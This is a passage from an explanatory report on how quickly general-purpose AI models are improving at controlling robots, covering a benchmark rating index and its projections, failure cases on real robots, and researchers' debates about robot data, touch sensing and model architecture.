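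Two other failures involved the robot's own body. While Astra was moving a book to tidy a desk, the robot's arm knocked other things to the floor and its elbow pushed the monitor out of place. While making breakfast, Astra held the refrigerator door open with one arm, but the door blocked the other arm from reaching the bacon. Astra needed to move the robot's base first, but it let go of the door to reach inside, and the door swung shut.

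In the egg example, deciding to turn off the burner took only eight seconds of the roughly 90-second delay. A faster way to reach the burner might have helped more than a faster decision.

These are a few selected episodes without success rates, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Turning the prototype into a full benchmark will also be difficult. It would need an automatic judge to recognize success, and vision-language models judging contact-heavy assembly reach at most 60% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Simulators can predict real results for short tabletop tasks, but nobody has shown that they can for long household chores.

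A running clock also makes scores depend on how quickly the model provider's servers respond. Some tests avoid this by advancing simulated time a fixed amount for each token the model produces. This makes results repeatable, but the simulated delay may differ from the delay on a real robot.

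## How fast is the gap closing, and what do researchers disagree about?

The top score on the Robot Intelligence Index, which rates robot policies by their benchmark results, rose more in the three months to November 2026 than in the whole year before. Most of that gain came from two models released eight days apart, so it is a poor guide to the pace of progress over the next year. Researchers disagree about what kind of system will close the remaining gap, and about whether anyone is collecting the data it needs.

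### The Robot Intelligence Index

The index works like a chess rating. Each policy has a number of points, and the difference between two policies gives the odds that one will outscore the other on the same benchmark:

odds = 10^(d / 400)

Here d is the lead in points. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. π0, which led the index in October 2024, has about 1,250 points. GPT-6.2 Astra has 2,051, so its odds of outscoring π0 are about 100 to 1.

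Playground, which publishes the index, tracks progress by the odds that the leading model beats π0. These odds doubled about every five months over two years, but have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. They rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the 12 months to August. On precision tasks, the odds showed no measurable progress in those 12 months and then rose 21-fold.

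Playground also measures the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months.

Current models still mostly fail at the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark that uses real robots. The table gives Playground's figures for the best language model and two projections for a year from now.

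| | Hardest tasks finished | Time per finished task | Token cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 1 in 10 | 30 minutes | $115 |
| In a year, at the two-year pace | About 1 in 4 | About 12 minutes | About $46 |
| In a year, at the pace since September | About 9 in 10 | About 3 minutes | About $12 |

The projected savings come entirely from failing less often. The figures are consistent with each attempt taking about three minutes and costing about $11.50. A finished task takes ten attempts on average when one in ten succeeds, and about 1.1 when nine in ten do.

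### Testing the extrapolation

The five-week doubling time comes from a curve fitted to very few releases. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra together added 281 points to the record, which multiplies the odds by five. In the two months before that, starting with GPT-6 Astra, the record rose only about 36 points. Fitting the same curve on November 8 would have shown slow growth since early September.

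The odds of winning a comparison also don't measure how many tasks a policy completes. Suppose one policy completes 2% of the tasks on every benchmark and another completes 10%. The second wins every comparison, so its rating could be hundreds of points higher even though it fails 90% of the tasks.

Playground's projection seems to allow for this. Doubling every five weeks for a year would multiply the odds of outscoring π0 by about 1,350. If the odds of finishing a task grew as fast, a success rate of one in ten would rise to more than 99 in 100. Reaching Playground's figure of nine in ten would require only an 81-fold rise in the odds of finishing a task. But the projection still assumes that the leader will gain about 1,250 points in a year, after gaining 800 in the past two years.

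The projection also counts only the time and tokens that failures use up, but the trials on real robots showed that a failed attempt can break something or stop the robot.

The benchmarks add uncertainty. In June, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* argued that robotics has many benchmarks but few up-to-date leaderboards, which makes it hard to tell which policies are better. An index makes policies easier to compare, but a policy's score still depends on its set-up. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on RoboDojo ranged from 6% to 54% depending on the harness and preparation, so a better harness could raise a policy's rating.

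Gains in simulation may not carry over to real work. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) points out that Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and it then walked in the real world without adjustments. The same approach works less well for many other tasks, and Lee thinks similar gaps explain why AI's progress on tests has changed most professions so little. At least some of the recent gain does carry over to real robot arms, since 量子位 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra doubled its predecessor's success rate on Ember-0.

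Current models can still score very low on new tests. According to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), a Chinese news report, both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam. The test opened to the public on November 28 with ten workplace scenarios, including making milk tea, making coffee and working as a cashier. Test designers usually look for tasks that current models fail, so a zero at launch is weak evidence of slow progress, and the score a year from now will be more informative.

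Playground also invites developers to have their models evaluated, so it benefits if they believe the rankings are changing fast, though it does publish both the slower and the faster projection. The slower projection, that models will complete one in four of the hardest tasks, is better supported because it is based on two years of releases. It could easily be too low if November's jump was the start of a trend.

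### Will general-purpose models absorb robotics?

Opinion split three ways at IROS, a large robotics conference, in late September, according to Chen Zhe, an investor cited in 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). About a third of the people there thought language models would eventually solve everything. The largest group expected general-purpose and robot-trained models to do different parts of the job, and the rest thought general-purpose models would never really master the physical world. These proportions are Chen's impression, not the result of a survey.

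Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, holds the first view, telling Williams that it is "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and movement. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, has gone further, saying that GPT-7 may arrive next year and bring a major breakthrough in embodied intelligence.

The autumn's results supported this view the most. In July, Anthropic reported that general-purpose models completed at most 5.5% of tasks when they controlled a simulated arm directly. By October, 未尽研究 reports, a team at NVIDIA had found that GPT-6 Astra scored 66.3% on RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks, higher than robot-trained models. Astra scored 74.8% when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, kept track of context and supplied tools. The benchmarks differ, so progress between the two tests can't account for the whole rise. NVIDIA also found that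 vague instructions lowered Astra's success only a little.

The source of the new ability is less clear. It may be a by-product of general intelligence, a view 未尽研究 attributes to Anthropic's researchers. If so, each new model should be better with robots, whether or not its developer cares about robotics. Playground's data partly support this view. Across 21 language models, those that write better code usually control robots better too, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

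But the newest leaders rate higher than their coding scores predict, GPT-6.2 Astra by 382 points and Fable 5.2 by 190. Taking general intelligence scores into account as well barely changes this. Compared with the previous version of each model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved much more at coding than GPT-6.2 Astra did, but it gained only 70 points on the index while Astra gained 317. Playground believes that some laboratories are now training their models specifically for robots, though it says public results can't confirm that this is the cause. OpenAI could have done so, because it rebuilt a humanoid robot laboratory in early 2025 and has collected large amounts of data there.

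If Playground is right, general-purpose models may be winning partly because they too have been trained on robot data. That would still support the expectation that a single model will do everything, but it would undercut the claim that robot data is unnecessary. A developer could settle the question by training two copies of a model, one with robot data and one without, and testing both on the same robots. Wang's prediction will be easier to check, because it will be wrong if GPT-7 is released and still can't reliably plug in a charger on a real robot.

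### A reasoning model and a separate controller

Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will "just take over everything". Shen told Williams that it is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed. On this view, a large model decides what to do, and a smaller, faster system carries it out.

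The Galbot Team's results partly fit this. π0.5 helped Astra on tasks that π0.5 had been trained on, but not on new tasks, where a generalist most needs help.

Systems built for robots can also still outperform general-purpose models. 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆* reports that Manifold AI's WorldScape R²SI scored 46.58 on the RoboDojo-Agent benchmark in October, compared with 28.97 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra came out a month later, so the lead may have shrunk.

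A November experiment suggests that the fast part doesn't have to be a trained network. In ACE-CaP-0, Claude Opus 5.5 helped develop programs for eight tasks on a real two-armed robot with three cameras. The programs then ran without the model and succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, or 92%, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026). This avoids long pauses during the task, because the model does its work before the robot starts. But someone has to know the task in advance, and a finished program can't call on the model when something unexpected happens.

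If programs like these came to handle contact and soft objects as well as trained controllers do, the division of labour would remain, but robot-trained models would no longer be part of it. The division would end if one model could run on board the robot, react to a slipping plate within tens of milliseconds and work out what to do in an unfamiliar kitchen. No current system comes close to doing all three.

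### More physical data

Generalist expects the shortage of robot data to be temporary. It trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch because it believes training from scratch always works best once there is enough data and computing power.

The company's goal, which others can check, is to reduce the hours of data a robot gets for a new task while raising its performance. It ultimately wants robots to perform whole categories of tasks they have never seen, at high speed and with no data for those tasks.

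So far, X has fallen as promised. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data per task for its 99% results, and GEN-1.5 could attempt short tasks after one demonstration, though it succeeded much less often. Evidence from the autumn was less favorable to the broader idea that robots need their own kind of model. Playground finds that models built for robots are still improving only at the slower two-year pace. Generalist's bet would look wrong if X stopped falling while the data kept growing, or if a model trained without Generalist's physical data matched the company's own model on difficult contact tasks in an independent test.

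Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, agrees that scaling will prevail but adds a second stage of training. Language models first imitated huge amounts of text and then improved through reinforcement learning. Vedder expects robots to follow the same path, with the reinforcement learning done in conventional simulators that copy real scenes. The main weakness of this approach is that simulators reproduce physical contact badly.

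In a May 2026 talk, *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, Jin objects to the whole comparison with language models. Small changes in an object, its surroundings or the robot's gripper can turn a practised task into a new one, and there is no end to such changes. In Jin's example, extra guidance given to a grasping policy while the robot was running could steer the arm around obstacles it hadn't seen before, but could not create a kind of movement that the policy had never learned. Weak guidance didn't move the arm far enough, and strong guidance distorted the movement. Jin concludes that robots must keep learning from experience after training.

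Physical Intelligence similarly argues that robots need practice, because telling a robot how to pick up a knife gives it little more than a starting point, just as telling someone how to play the violin does. GPT-6 Astra is a partial counterexample. It stacked blocks and folded clothes on real robots without practising on them first, but its failures with plugs fit the company's argument.

### The 100,000-year data gap

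Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but researchers disagree about when. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) starts from an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The estimate traces back to a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of data and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

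Goldberg sees problems with two shortcuts, simulation and online video. Simulation works well for flying and walking, but less well for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from it. Goldberg recommends putting robots to work on narrow jobs first, using conventional engineering wherever learning is unreliable, and collecting data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years from robots that sort packages.

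The one-year estimate quickly became outdated. Generalist has half a million hours of data, or about 57 years. Cheng reports in *Is the frontier of humanoid robotics shifting from hardware to intelligence?* that the Chinese company Galbot has a million hours of human data, or about 114 years, and 80,000 hours of real-world feedback, or about nine years. Much of this data records people rather than robots, so it isn't what Goldberg was counting. The calculation also assumes that collection never speeds up. A 57-year dataset that doubled every year would exceed 100,000 years of data in about 11 years.

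*Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) repeated the argument in January. Results that autumn cast doubt on its main assumption, that robots need about as much data of their own as language models needed text. GPT-6 Astra uses what it learned elsewhere to do many tabletop tasks without demonstrations. But the results also support Goldberg's advice, because Astra benefits from the kind of engineering he recommends. It relies on inverse kinematics to move an arm, and it inserted connectors far more reliably when ordinary software checked the force.

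The strongest evidence against the data gap would be a robot that reliably handles unfamiliar contact tasks after training on a few decades of physical data. Current systems are reliable only on tasks that allow a loose grip and rough placement, or on tasks they have practised.

### The missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, whose laboratory produced the can-collecting robot Herbert, thinks much of the new data is the wrong kind. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticized companies that train humanoids on videos of people's hands. His argument begins with machine learning's successes in speech, images and language, which all depend on carefully designed ways of preparing data. For speech recognition, engineers first split the sound into short frames and frequency bands. Much of that processing comes from telephone research into which parts of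 a voice a listener needs.

People have long recorded and shared sounds and pictures, but they have no established way to record a touch and play it back. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, with roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a person took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With numb fingertips, the same person fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

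Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. Most policies turn the current sensor readings directly into a movement. People seem instead to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that robot dexterity in real use may improve markedly but will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he still expected no generally available dexterous robot hands before 2030. He also pointed out that no laboratory had shown a robot getting around an ordinary home, with its steps and clutter. Figure's later test in 30 unfamiliar homes weakens that criticism, but tidying a living room doesn't show that a robot can handle steps.

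Benjie Holson, a colleague Brooks relied on, has since changed his mind about vision. Holson had proposed a set of everyday challenges for humanoids, such as cleaning peanut butter off a hand. He expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robots managed without it after enough video demonstrations. Holson told Scientific American that he "wildly underestimated" robots that use only vision and simple grippers.

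Those robots had practised the tasks, so their success doesn't show that vision is enough for new ones. The autumn's results with robot hands seem more favourable to Brooks. GPT-6 Astra could barely turn a cylinder in its fingers in simulation, and half of its grasping attempts with real multi-fingered hands failed. The ContactBench results showed that adding touch sensors hasn't solved the problem, though Brooks could reply that those sensors are still far too crude.

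The match demonstration is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the person did eventually light the match. Touch at the fingertips made the task faster and easier but wasn't necessary. The rest of the hand could still feel, though, and most robots don't have that much sensation in their hands. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* argues that a household robot could be five times slower than a person and keep its value if it works while its owner is out. So a robot that can't feel with its fingertips might be clumsy but still useful.

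"Pathetic" is hard to measure, but some results would clearly count against Brooks's claim, such as a robot hand trained without touch data picking up and sorting small, unfamiliar objects in a paid job about as fast as a person.

### Wang He's test

In August, Wang He, the founder of Galbot, proposed a test for the "ChatGPT moment" in robotics that doesn't depend on any of these theories. Robots should succeed 70 to 80% of the time, zero-shot, at common skills that people learn without special training, and ordinary users should be able to adapt a robot to their own home or workplace at low cost.

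No published result clearly meets the first condition. NVIDIA's 74.8% is in the right range, but it comes from simulated tabletop tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41.2% on Ember-0's real arms. In unfamiliar homes, Figure's robots completed 56% of their attempts at a few kinds of chore that the company had chosen.

Progress on the second condition is harder to measure. GEN-1.5's single demonstrations come close to what Wang describes. In Galbot's method, a user wears a camera while doing a job and the robot's model adapts to the video, but Cheng gives no success rates for it.

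No one can yet say that a robot has passed the test, because Wang didn't specify which skills count as common or how long the robot may take. GPT-6 Astra could pass if the list were mostly block stacking and there were no time limit, but it would fail if the list included plugging in a phone. Even a robot that clearly passed would be unreliable at longer chores, since a 75% success rate per skill gives only about a 24% chance of completing five skills in a row.
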